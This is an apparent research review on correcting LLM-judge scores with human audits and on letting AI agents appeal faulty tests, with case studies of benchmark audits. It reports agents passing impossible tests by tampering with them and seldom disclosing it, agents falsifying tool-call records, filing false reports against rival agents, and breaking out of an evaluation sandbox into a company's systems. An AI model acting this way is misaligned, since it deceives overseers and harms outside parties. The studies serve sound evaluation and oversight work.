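The two corrections give different results when a developer reuses an old audit. Suppose the judge passes 30% of a new system's outputs and nobody audits them. If the judge's average error is unchanged, the corrected score is 27.1%. If *a* and *b* are unchanged, it is 24.0%. If the share of the judge's passes that are wrong and the share of its fails that are wrong are both unchanged, it is 29.9%. The developer cannot tell from the old audit which of these assumptions holds.

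Lee and colleagues prefer their estimator because it remains valid when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, as long as *a* and *b* stay the same. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise when the audit is a random sample of the outputs being scored. Running a new audit for each system matters more than the choice of estimator, because judges that favour their own model family will have different error rates for different systems.

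*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives an invented example in which a fresh audit changes the conclusion. A student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an AI system's answers. Over 60 items, the judge scores the new mode 0.08 points lower, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the result looks like a tie. But the judge gives longer answers higher scores, and the new mode's answers are shorter. The student labels 15 random items from each version without knowing which version produced them, and the corrected comparison shows that the new mode helps. The example was built to produce this result, so it does not indicate how often an audit would change the conclusion of a real comparison.

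### Auditing some cases more than others

A developer who worries about false passes may want to audit more of the outputs that the grader passed. The plain average difference is then misleading, because it overrepresents those outputs. The remedy is to weight each audited case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, write this as a corrected value for every case:

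corrected value = g + (S/π) × (h − g)

Here *g* is the grader's score, *h* is the human score, and π is the case's chance of selection. *S* is 1 if a person graded the case and 0 otherwise. Over repeated random selections, *S*/π averages 1, so each case's corrected value averages *h*, however bad *g* is. The corrected score is the mean of these values over all cases.

The table shows three ways to allocate 450 labels in the running example, assuming the error rates stay the same. The margins are slightly narrower than the one above because each design sets in advance how many passes and fails to label.

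| Passes audited | Fails audited | False passes found | False fails found | Unweighted score | Weighted score | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 225 | 22 | 9 | 47.1% | 47.1% | ±2.3 |
| 400 | 50 | 39 | 2 | 41.8% | 47.1% | ±3.1 |
| 270 | 180 | 26 | 7 | 45.8% | 47.1% | ±2.3 |

In the second row, each audited pass stands for 12.5 outputs and each audited fail for 100. This audit finds the most false passes, which is useful for studying them, but the overall score becomes less certain because the audit includes only 50 fails. The third row is close to the most precise split, but it improves on equal auditing by less than a tenth of a point.

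Weighting can't correct for a group that the audit leaves out. If people checked 450 of the automated grader's passes and none of its fails, the weighted score would be about 45.1%, because it would be corrected for false passes but not for false fails.

Weighting also lets the developer use reviews already done through escalation to estimate the overall score. If people review every escalated case, each has a selection chance of 1 and counts once. The developer can then audit, say, 3% of the remaining cases at random and count each audited case about 33 times. The same method works for appeals if people review every contested case and the random audit covers the uncontested ones. The combined estimate includes every reversal without assuming that the reversal rate among escalated or contested cases is typical of all cases.

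Wang and Li also found that corrected results had smaller errors when models supplied a probability for each category instead of a single label. They had three language models classify social-science texts and used human labels to correct statistical analyses of the results. Using probabilities reduced the errors in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8% with the direct correction above. The study did not grade AI outputs, but when an LLM judge is 60% sure of a pass, recording 0.6 may likewise be more useful than recording 1.

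### How many human labels an audit needs

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, offers a way to choose the size of an audit in advance. The developer first works out *n\**, the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a grader. The other ingredients are *N*, the number of outputs that the judge scores, and R², the squared correlation between the human scores and the best prediction of them from the judge's scores. Kim's variance formula, rearranged, gives the number of human labels:

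n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n\* − R²)

With an *n\** of 200 and an R² of 0.7, people need to label 65 outputs if the judge scores 2,000, and about 93 if it scores 400. However many outputs the judge scores, people must label at least n\*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

That floor limits how many human labels even a good judge can save. When a judge and people pass similar shares of outputs, kappa roughly equals the correlation between their verdicts. The LongDS-Bench judge, with a kappa of 0.86, therefore has an R² of about 0.75 and can replace at most three quarters of the human labels. A judge with a kappa of 0.65 can replace at most about 42%, but it is still worth using. Kim argues that a judge does not need high agreement with people to be useful in this role.

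Having the judge score more outputs helps little unless the judge is informative. For an *n\** of 100, doubling the judge's sample from 200 to 400 lowers the number of human labels needed from 33 to 25 if R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1.

Kim also calculated the benefit of auditing more heavily where the judge is less reliable. With an R² of 0.8 on one group of outputs and 0.1 on another, this reduced the number of labels needed by up to 12.9% compared with auditing both groups equally. With 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. Auditing the wrong group more heavily can increase the number of labels by far more than this. In an example with two groups of 500 outputs, the best allocation needed 94 labels, while one that concentrated on the group the judge already graded well needed 195 for the same precision.

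R² has to come from a pilot study, and a small or unrepresentative pilot can make the judge look better than it is. The audit will then be too small, so Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low R².

Choosing the sample deliberately can also reduce the number of human labels needed, though it requires grades from other models. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge agrees with people. It draws 20 random subsets of the outputs and measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each. People then label only the subset where this agreement is closest to its value for all outputs. Across 15 datasets, the average error was 18.7% lower than with an ordinary random sample.

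Unell and colleagues accept some bias to get this accuracy. Their method uses agreement between models as a guide to agreement with people, which may be less reliable when models share errors. The method is better suited to quickly checking whether a judge is good enough to use than to making a correction that needs a guaranteed interval.

### Audits that run continuously

An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the developer fixed the size of the audit in advance. If they check the interval after every batch of labels and stop when they like the result, the chance that it misses the true score rises above 5%. But developers have good reason to want to stop early when each label takes an expert an hour.

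*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which outputs people audit. As each output arrives, several cheap automated judges score it, and the method sets the chance of a human audit. A random draw then decides whether a person also grades it. At first every output has the same chance. Once people have labelled about 30, the method starts to estimate which outputs' human scores are hard to predict, and audits those outputs more often. The chance never falls below a fixed minimum, so every kind of output can still be audited.

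The interval comes from imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true score, a bettor starts with $1 and bets against that value as labels come in. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the bettor ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The method rejects each value whose bettor has reached $20, and the remaining values form the 95% interval. Because the 5% limit covers the whole run, the developer can check the interval at any time and stop when it is narrow enough.

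Gao and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated items with three judges. To reach an interval 10 points wide, their method needed 620 human labels on average, compared with 880 for prediction-powered inference with equal auditing. Being able to stop at any time makes the interval wider, though. By the end of the simulation, with about 2,000 labels, the continuous interval was 5.4 points wide, versus 3.4 for an interval calculated only once, at the end.

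In one version of the simulation, all three judges failed on the same items. A hidden quality of each item influenced both the human verdict and the judges' scores, but on about 8% of the items its effect on every judge was reversed, so a quality that made people more likely to pass an item made the judges score it lower. The intervals still contained the true score at least 95% of the time, and the method needed fewer labels than the alternatives. The shared failure did not invalidate the intervals because the method's guarantee depends on the random selection of items for human labeling, not on the judges being accurate or independent.

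The study also tested choosing items to audit by how much the judges disagreed. In the basic simulation, this rule needed markedly more labels than equal auditing, while a rule based on the judges' uncertainty did about as well. The learned rule saved 10.4% of the labels for an interval six points wide. Disagreement was a poor way to choose cases for measuring the overall score, though it may still be a good way to find individual errors to fix.

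The guarantee assumes that the outputs all come from the same source. If a developer updates the graded system during the audit, the interval describes neither version, so the audit has to start again.

### What the correction cannot remove

All of these methods treat the human label as the truth, so human mistakes carry over into the corrected score. An audit reveals errors that judges share with each other, but not errors they share with the human annotators. Suppose nine of the 450 audited outputs were bad, but both the judge and the annotator passed them. The true pass rate would then be about 45.1%, but the corrected score would still be 47.1%. Extra labels with the same flaw would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

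Readers of an evaluation can judge its human labels only if the evaluator describes them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It applies to the reports developers publish about their models, and three of its 28 criteria concern AI models used as graders.

Under these criteria, the evaluator should name the grading model and describe any changes to it. They should also describe the rubric and instructions, provide an example prompt, and state whether the final score combines several grading runs. They should state whether they checked the grader against human experts, another automated grader or nothing. For a human check, the report should give the number of experts and their qualifications. To earn full credit, the report must give a measure of agreement and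 state whether the check covered all the outputs or only some.

In STREAM's model answer, three experts with doctorates in microbiology graded a random 10% sample (192 of 1,920 responses). Their scores had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the automated grader's. That is more than many evaluations disclose, but a correlation does not show whether the grader is too generous or too harsh, and the criterion does not ask for a corrected score. An evaluator can also earn full credit by briefly explaining why it did not check the grader, because STREAM assesses how completely a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation is.

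An evaluator who follows the model answer already has what the correction needs. With a judge as accurate as the one in the running example, 192 random human labels would give a corrected pass rate with a margin of about 3.7 points. The report would only need to add the number of false passes and the number of false fails in the sample.

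## Appeals raised by the system being graded

A person who audits a score may overlook a fault in the test behind it. The graded system may run into the fault first, because it has to satisfy both the instructions and the test. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gives an example from a programming contest. One case of the problem asks for numbers A and M such that A³ is the lowest positive power of A that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by M. The pairs (2, 7) and (4, 9) both work, and the instructions accept any valid pair, but the test accepts only (2, 7).

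An agent that answers 4 and 9 has solved the problem but still fails the test. If it gives up, it is wrongly scored as a failure. If it passes by doing something the instructions prohibit, the good score hides the fault in the test. The developer learns that the test needs fixing only if the agent reports the fault.

Agents' runs are already a major source of evidence about faulty tasks. *Avalon-M1* (2026), on reinforcement learning in automatically graded environments, lists faults including swapped arguments, wrong reference answers and unpassable tasks. Agents' runs, not code review, revealed many of the types of fault it lists. A false fail does lasting damage in reinforcement learning because training treats it as a real outcome. False fails also depend on how the agent behaved, so they bias what it learns rather than just adding noise.

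### An option to flag the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what agents do when a test contradicts the instructions. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks and had a language model alter the tests by changing one expected result or adding a check that contradicted an existing one. No correct solution can pass the altered tests, so every pass is illegitimate. The harder set has 349 tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects.

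The prompt told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but GPT-5 still got illegitimate passes on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests and 76% of those with one wrong expected result.

Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a way to appeal. An agent that found an error in the task could request human intervention by submitting a fixed phrase, which ended the run. On the tasks with contradictory checks, this option cut illegitimate passes from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which started at about 50%.

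Part of the improvement may occur because the option ends the run. Without it, agents had to keep working and received a failure message after each unsuccessful submission. But allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average rate of illegitimate passes from 33% to 38%, so repeated failures probably explain only a small part of the drop for the OpenAI models.

Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance on the original, sound tasks as "relatively small". Because a flag ended the run, this loss includes every sound task that an agent flagged but would otherwise have solved. It does not include flags on sound tasks that the agent would have failed anyway, though these would also take up a reviewer's time. The fixed phrase gave no explanation, so the reviewer would have to find the fault alone.

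On shorter tasks, changing the prompt could be enough. On single-function problems with contradictory checks, GPT-5's rate was 92% when the prompt asked it to pass all the tests and 1% when the prompt asked it to stop at any flawed test and explain the flaw. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%, and did not significantly affect either model's performance on the original problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and the option to flag the task made a larger difference.

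### A reporting tool and a written policy

Gomez tested whether agents would also explain what was wrong. The study used nine programming problems with known faults in their tests or reference answers. Eight models from five companies attempted each problem five times per condition, for a total of 360 runs in each.

The reporting tool prompted the agent for the type of problem, an assessment of it, the approaches the agent had tried and a recommendation for a human reviewer. The policy document listed prohibited ways of passing. Some agents had both the tool and the policy, some had one, and some had neither. Another group had only a short instruction in the prompt not to pass by illegitimate means.

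Gomez counted a run as illegitimate if the agent used prohibited means, whether or not its solution was correct. Across the four main conditions, agents interfered with the tests in 95 runs and submitted a correct solution in 70 of those. Only 3 of the 95 submissions disclosed the interference. The third column of the table, calculated from Gomez's counts, leaves out runs with both interference and a correct solution.

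| Condition | Illegitimate runs | Without correct solutions | Runs with a report | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 15.3% | Not available | 50.6% |
| Short instruction | 16.9% | 7.8% | Not available | 50.3% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 10.6% | 16.4% | 53.6% |
| Policy | 9.7% | 4.7% | Not available | 53.1% |
| Both | 5.3% | 3.6% | 26.4% | 52.5% |

Combining the policy with the tool worked best on either count, but the benefit of adding the tool depends on which runs are counted as illegitimate. By Gomez's definition, adding it reduced illegitimate runs from 35 to 19. If correct solutions are excluded, the reduction is from 17 to 13, which could easily be chance.

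Combining the tool with the policy eliminated illegitimate runs for six of the eight models. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 24.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 17.8%. Flash became slightly worse with either one alone, and it filed no reports when it had both.

The share of illegitimate runs without either measure also varied greatly among the nine problems, from 2.5% on one to 77.5% on the one with the numbers A and M. The 360 runs therefore contain much less information about other faulty problems than one would expect from their number. Gomez still found a clear effect in the most cautious analysis, where the odds of an illegitimate run without either measure were 5.6 times the odds with both (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 14.6).

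The choice of models probably exaggerates the effect a little. Gomez screened 14 models and, with one exception chosen earlier, kept only those with an illegitimate rate of at least 8%. The screening runs also served as the baseline, so a model whose rate was unusually high by chance would tend to have a lower one on its next runs anyway.

Agents were strongly encouraged to use the reporting tool. According to its description, a report was always preferable to a manipulated solution. Agents with both measures also had to report any conflict between the task and the policy, and their prompt included an assurance that a report did not count as a failure. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of a reporting tool and instructions to use it. Agents might use a tool with a neutral description far less.

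With the tool alone, agents filed 59 reports, but the number of illegitimate runs fell by only 31, so not every report replaced an illegitimate run. Many reports probably came from runs in which the agent would have stayed honest without the tool. Those reports are still useful for finding faults.

The share of problems solved was 1.9 percentage points higher with both measures than with neither, but the 95% interval runs from 5.4 points lower to 9.2 points higher, so a moderate loss is possible. An agent could also report a fault and still submit a correct solution, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 10 of the 24 runs in which it filed a report with both measures in place. The faulty test had failed all ten solutions, so each would have deserved a changed score on appeal.

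### How accurate the reports were

Of the 154 reports agents filed, 153 (99.4%) named the problem's actual fault. The figure was 85.8% when an automated monitor searched the agents' reasoning and code comments for complaints about the tests. Agents' reasoning is often tentative, but the reporting tool prompts them for a diagnosis and supporting evidence.

No person appears to have read the reports. Each agent received a fixed message saying that its report was "queued for human review", but Gomez describes no such review. GPT-4o, an older model than any of the eight that wrote the reports, compared each report with a description of the known fault. A real reviewer would have to work out whether the fault existed without such a description.

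An appendix to the study also conflicts with the accuracy figure. It describes some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's reports as targeting problems with no catalogued fault, but all nine problems had one, and GPT-4o marked all 43 of Gemini's reports as accurate. A human check of even a few dozen reports would have helped settle this.

The more serious gap is that every report concerned a faulty problem. Gomez ran nine sound problems as a control, but only with agents that had neither the tool nor the policy. The study therefore shows that agents can describe a real fault well, but it does not measure how often they would report a fault that does not exist.

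Even a low rate of false appeals matters because sound tasks usually outnumber faulty ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks are faulty and agents report 26.4% of them, the rate in Gomez's study when both measures were used. The table shows how the value of a report depends on the rate of false appeals, using invented rates.

| Sound tasks reported as faulty | Correct reports | False reports | Share of reports that are correct |
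|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13 | 1 | 93% |
| 1% | 13 | 10 | 58% |
| 2% | 13 | 19 | 41% |
| 5% | 13 | 48 | 22% |

A developer could measure this rate by offering the tool on both the original and altered tasks in ImpossibleBench. Reports on the altered tasks would show how many faults agents catch. If people first checked the original tasks for faults, reports on those tasks would show how many false appeals agents make.

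### Faults that go unreported

An agent can only appeal against errors it can see. In Gomez's study, the agents could read some of the tests, but others stayed hidden until the final grading. One of the nine problems had a wrong reference answer that appeared only in the hidden tests, so agents almost never reported it.

This fault distorted the scores more than any other. Across all five conditions, the original tests failed 388 correct solutions, and 183 of these (47%) were solutions to that one problem. Only an audit of the hidden tests, or an appeal after the agent or its developer had seen the result, could have uncovered it.

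Agents also left many visible faults unreported. The monitor found an accurate description of the fault in the agent's reasoning or comments in 275 of the 720 runs with a reporting tool, and reports identified the fault in another 73. Agents had noticed the fault in at least 348 runs but filed accurate reports in only 153 of those (44%), so the absence of a report is weak evidence that a test is sound.

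Some models appeal far more often than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed 43 reports in 90 runs, while Gemini 3.5 Flash filed 4 and Kimi K2.7 Code filed 3. Yet correcting the faulty tests raised Flash's score by 25 percentage points, slightly more than the 22 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a developer changed only the scores that a model contested, Flash would lose credit for correct work because it rarely files reports. When a fault is confirmed, the developer should therefore rescore every system that attempted the task.

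### Disclosure after an illegitimate pass

An agent that has not reported a fault may still admit how it passed. Ghosh (2026) tested this in *Truthgate* with the single-function tasks from ImpossibleBench and three current Claude models. Sonnet 5.5 passed illegitimately on 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Another nine illegitimate passes came from runs whose prompt warned that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, bringing the total to 55.

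After each run, Ghosh asked the model to write a final report on what it had changed, why, and anything else the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the illegitimate solution, and a person checked each of these labels. Before the request, Sonnet had mentioned none of its 47 illegitimate passes, Opus none of its 5, and Haiku 2 of its 3. Sonnet and Opus had mostly written no visible text, so these omissions don't show that they were trying to hide anything.

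An LLM judge that read only the final reports identified all 55 illegitimate passes and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Three of those five runs were on a task that was supposed to be sound but whose test contradicted its instructions, so asking for a report also exposed a fault in the original benchmark.

The agent had already passed when it received the request, and its answer could not lower its score. If developers start subtracting points for such admissions, agents may make fewer of them, especially if the scores are used in training. All the models and the judge also came from one company, and Ghosh notes that the wording of the request invited disclosure.

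Ghosh also tried to prevent illegitimate passes by adding a single sentence to Sonnet's prompt. On the same 60 impossible tasks, mentioning an AI reviewer reduced the number of these passes from 22 to 8. Mentioning a human reviewer, or only that the session was recorded, reduced it to 6. A plain prohibition, with no mention of an observer, reduced it to 1. Sonnet still passed 28 or 29 of 30 original tasks with each sentence, compared with 29 without any.

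These sentences take almost no effort to add, but agents still need a way to report faults. Without one, the results don't distinguish an agent that honestly fails an impossible task from one that fails a sound task. An earlier pilot by Ghosh suggests that a direct request can help. When the prompt prohibited changes to the tests and asked a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to say if they could not all pass, the model reported the failure in all 12 runs.

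### The Hugging Face incident as a grading matter

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident.

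Some earlier training tasks were impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a spreadsheet task from May that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on online files and the agent had no internet access. Another task required a protein database file that the agent could not reach. In both cases the agent kept looking for a way around the obstacle. In *What Happened*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for giving its models no way to earn a reward by pointing out such errors.

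It is less clear how many tasks in the July evaluation were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they improvised during the incident. OpenAI's account supports only the claim that some tasks may have no known solution, though Gomez calls them impossible as configured. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a file is missing but may be unable to confirm an agent's report that a very hard task has no solution, and the agent may simply have failed.

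The agents also misunderstood how the evaluation would score them. Some had read public material about it and concluded that the grader would check both the final answer and how they had found it. Most already had the correct answer but believed it would not count because they had obtained it illegitimately, so some continued their intrusion for days. This could not raise their scores, because OpenAI's own version of the grader checked only the answer.

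Gomez argues that a person could have corrected this false belief if the agents had reported it. That is plausible, but a person replying honestly would also have had to tell the agents that an illegitimate answer would get credit. It would have been better to stop the run and repair the grader, which was giving false passes. A report about a grader can thus be useful even when it describes the grader incorrectly, because it prompts someone to check.

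### Rewarding agents for reports

Gomez notes that after the incident, OpenAI proposed training with graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Such a reward could make agents report broken tasks habitually, rather than only in response to one prompt, but it also gives them a new score to pursue.

A simple model shows how the reward would have to work. Suppose a pass is worth 1 point and a fail 0. A report earns *r* points if a reviewer confirms it and loses *c* points if the reviewer rejects it, and *q* is the chance of confirmation. An agent that maximises its expected score will report when

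r × q − c × (1 − q) > expected score from continuing

An agent might have a 10% chance of solving a hard but sound task. If every fault report earned 0.5 points without review, the agent would do better on average by reporting a fault than by attempting the task. With review, a confirmed report could earn 0.5 points and a rejected one lose 0.2. If the reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly confirming the fault, a false report has an expected score of −0.165, so the agent does better by attempting the task, which has an expected score of 0.1.

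On a faulty task, a report with a 90% chance of confirmation is worth 0.43 points under the same rules. That is more than an honest fail, but less than an illegitimate pass that the grader would accept 60% of the time. So rewarding reports would not be enough unless the developer also caught most illegitimate passes or raised the reward for a confirmed report. These numbers are invented, but the same comparison applies to any reward.

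The penalty also has a cost. If reviewers often reject correct reports, a large penalty will teach agents to stay silent about real faults.

### False reports and how to verify them

Agents can use a reporting system strategically. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) placed several agents in simulated environments where they could report each other for breaking rules. Some agents, including ones fine-tuned to behave badly, filed false reports to eliminate competitors. In two of the environments, agents merely prompted to behave badly filed as many false reports as the fine-tuned agents only when the prompt also hinted at using reports as a weapon. In a third, a fishing simulation, the prompted agents filed far more than the fine-tuned ones.

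An LLM judge labelled each agent as a rule-breaker or not, and reports against agents it had not labelled as rule-breakers counted as false. A more expensive judge agreed with the labels for 81% to 89% of agents and found that the first judge missed violations more often than it wrongly flagged them. The estimates of rule-breaking are therefore conservative, as Ye and Steinhardt point out. But the same bias may inflate the number of false reports, because an accurate report against a rule-breaker the judge missed would count as false.

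In these reports, agents accused other agents, whereas an appeal against a grader disputes a test. The same motive could still arise in an evaluation that ranks systems against each other. A system could gain by reporting a task on which its rivals did better, if the report got the task removed. It could also gain by reporting every task it failed, if each report removed the task from its score. Gomez saw no strategic reports, but each agent in that study worked alone and had no competitor.

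Agents may also fabricate the evidence in a report. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier AI models, independently investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Gomez, METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it reviewed contained deliberately falsified tool calls (records of the actions an agent takes through software). At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

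A reviewer should check a report against a record that the agent cannot change. In Ghosh's system, software outside the agent's environment signs a log of every tool call, and separate tests run on a copy of the agent's work after it stops. In three runs, the log revealed interference with the tests that had left no trace in the final files. In 5 of 40 runs in another experiment, the agent's first written report claimed that the tests had passed when the agent had not yet run them. The agent corrected all five reports before it finished, so only the log preserved the false claims.

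A reviewer can use the log to confirm what the agent did, but not whether the test was wrong. To judge the test, the reviewer can work out from the instructions alone what counts as a correct answer. Gomez had two language models, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, each write a program to check solutions. The models read only the problem statement, not the original test or any agent's solution, so a persuasive report could not influence them.

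Gomez compared the two on 424 runs where the verdict based on Fable's program differed from the original test's. They agreed on 398. In ten others, Gomez found outdated results in the Gomez data through the comparison, and correcting them changed five runs from unsolved to solved. Fourteen differed because the study had also judged the agent's conduct, and two could not be compared. None of the differences came from a disagreement about what the problem required.

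This method works well for programming problems with exact instructions, but two models could misread a vague instruction in the same way. If a task is badly written, a person has to decide what its author meant.

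## Appeals raised by developers, users and outside auditors

Developers have a reason to contest false fails but none to report false passes. In the running example of 10,000 outputs, a developer's appeals can correct at most the 200 false fails, or 29% of the 689 errors. The 489 false passes will remain unless someone else has a reason to expose them and enough access to find them.

### What the losing party knows

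Economists have studied similar incentives in the courts. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistaken decisions. Because the higher court hears only some cases, an appeals process can cost less than making every trial more careful. The argument also explains why the disappointed litigant, rather than the higher court, starts the appeal.

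In the running example, only 4% of the 5,000 fails are wrong, so a reviewer who checked 200 of them at random would find about eight errors. A developer who knew exactly which fails were wrong could find all 200 errors with 200 appeals. Real developers will fall somewhere in between, because a system's wrong answers can look right to its makers too.

The argument depends on weak appeals being rare, and Edward Schwartz questioned that premise in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*. If everyone who appealed had a good case, a judge could treat the appeal itself as evidence of an error and reverse the decision without reading the file, which would give people with weak cases a reason to appeal. Shavell had assumed that judges look only at what happened at the trial, and he defended that assumption in his *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996).

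Weak appeals are a bigger problem for benchmarks than for courts, because a litigant usually has to pay a lawyer, while a developer could have a language model draft appeals against all 5,000 fails. At 15 minutes per appeal, reviewers would need 1,250 hours to find the same 200 errors.

Appeals may also improve first decisions. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argued that adjudicators decide better when they expect an appeal against a bad ruling, and that the appeals process costs little if few appeals then follow. The prospect of an appeal cannot change how a test suite grades, but it can make the people who build the benchmark more careful, though only if a published error would harm them. They may check less carefully if they expect others to find the faults.

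Rivals gain from exposing a false pass, since it lowers a competitor's score. But they usually don't have the competitor's outputs, which they would need to identify one. Outside auditors can find false passes if the tests and outputs are public, though they often have interests of their own.

### Challenges to four benchmarks

OpenAI audited two programming benchmarks that are used to grade its own models. It reported on SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and on SWE-bench Pro in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected its own mathematics benchmark and listed the changes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for literature research, challenged the answers in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500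 expert-written questions. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, then ran its own check.

| Benchmark | Who raised the challenge | Who reviewed it | Faults found | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, a graded party | At least six engineers per task | 82 of 138 audited tasks | OpenAI stopped reporting scores |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, a graded party | Five engineers per task, and separately a researcher with AI agents | 200 or 249 of 731 tasks | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation |
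| FrontierMath | Epoch AI, the benchmark's maker | Epoch AI, using AI and human review | 147 of 350 problems | Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | FutureHouse, which had tested its own agent | FutureHouse's agent and outside experts, then Scale AI | About 29% of 321 chemistry and biology questions | Scale AI revised its paper, and FutureHouse released a vetted subset |

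None of these challenges went to a reviewer independent of both the benchmark and the systems it grades.

### Audits that start from failures

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in a real software project, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI created it in 2024 from 1,699 older tasks, after three experts had reviewed each one. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the slow progress was due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs.

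In 49 of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the task description never mentions. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In 26 others, the tests checked for features that the description leaves out, and 7 had other faults. These 82 tasks are 59.4% of those audited and 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

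OpenAI chose these tasks for the audit because a model had failed them, so the audit resembled a developer's appeal. It was well suited to finding false failures, but it left out the other 362 tasks, some of which may have tests that accept faulty fixes.

OpenAI published evidence against its own scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on memorized release notes from the project, which named a parameter missing from the task description. Memorized details like this can let a model pass a test that it would fail if it worked only from the description. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks.

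OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then audited it. An automated filter analyzed the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Engineers judged each flagged task before they saw the filter's analysis. They considered 249 tasks broken, while a researcher working with AI agents counted 200. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

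OpenAI's account describes no human review of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. If engineers had checked a random sample of just 59 of those tasks and found no faults, OpenAI could have been 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the 445 were broken.

The filter was also likely to miss false passes, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrongly accepted fix leaves no such record. Engineers named weak tests as the most common issue on 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

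The published figures still show that some passes were undeserved or lucky. The best score in OpenAI's account is 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The researcher counted only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 of the passes came from broken ones. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, which raises that minimum to 105. Weak tests were the main fault on only about 30 tasks by the researcher's count and about 69 by the engineers', so some passes must have come from tasks with other main faults. On those tasks, the model may have guessed an unstated detail or copied the original fix.

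### Outsiders who look for false passes

An outside auditor had warned about weak tests the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a check of 100 random tasks with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Lenient tests were common. One task was to add a way to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked the new feature. The auditor also found tests that would fail a correct program. In one task, the tests expected an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", because the project had made that mistake at the time.

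Academic auditors have found many faults that raise scores. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes faults in several benchmarks. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, lists six of them, five of which overstate performance. In τ-bench, which tests agents in customer service, an agent could score by listing every possible answer, which overstated performance by 40%. The sixth fault, in OSWorld, lowered scores because changes to websites had broken the grader.

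METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looked for false passes by having software project maintainers review AI-written patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the automated tests. The patches came from several models, and the maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes for comparison. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one a maintainer would reject, which assumes that the tests never fail good work. METR considered this assumption fairly reasonable, but OpenAI had just found that the tests sometimes do fail good work on the harder tasks. METR's design could find only false passes, while OpenAI's mostly found false fails, and neither is enough to correct the overall score.

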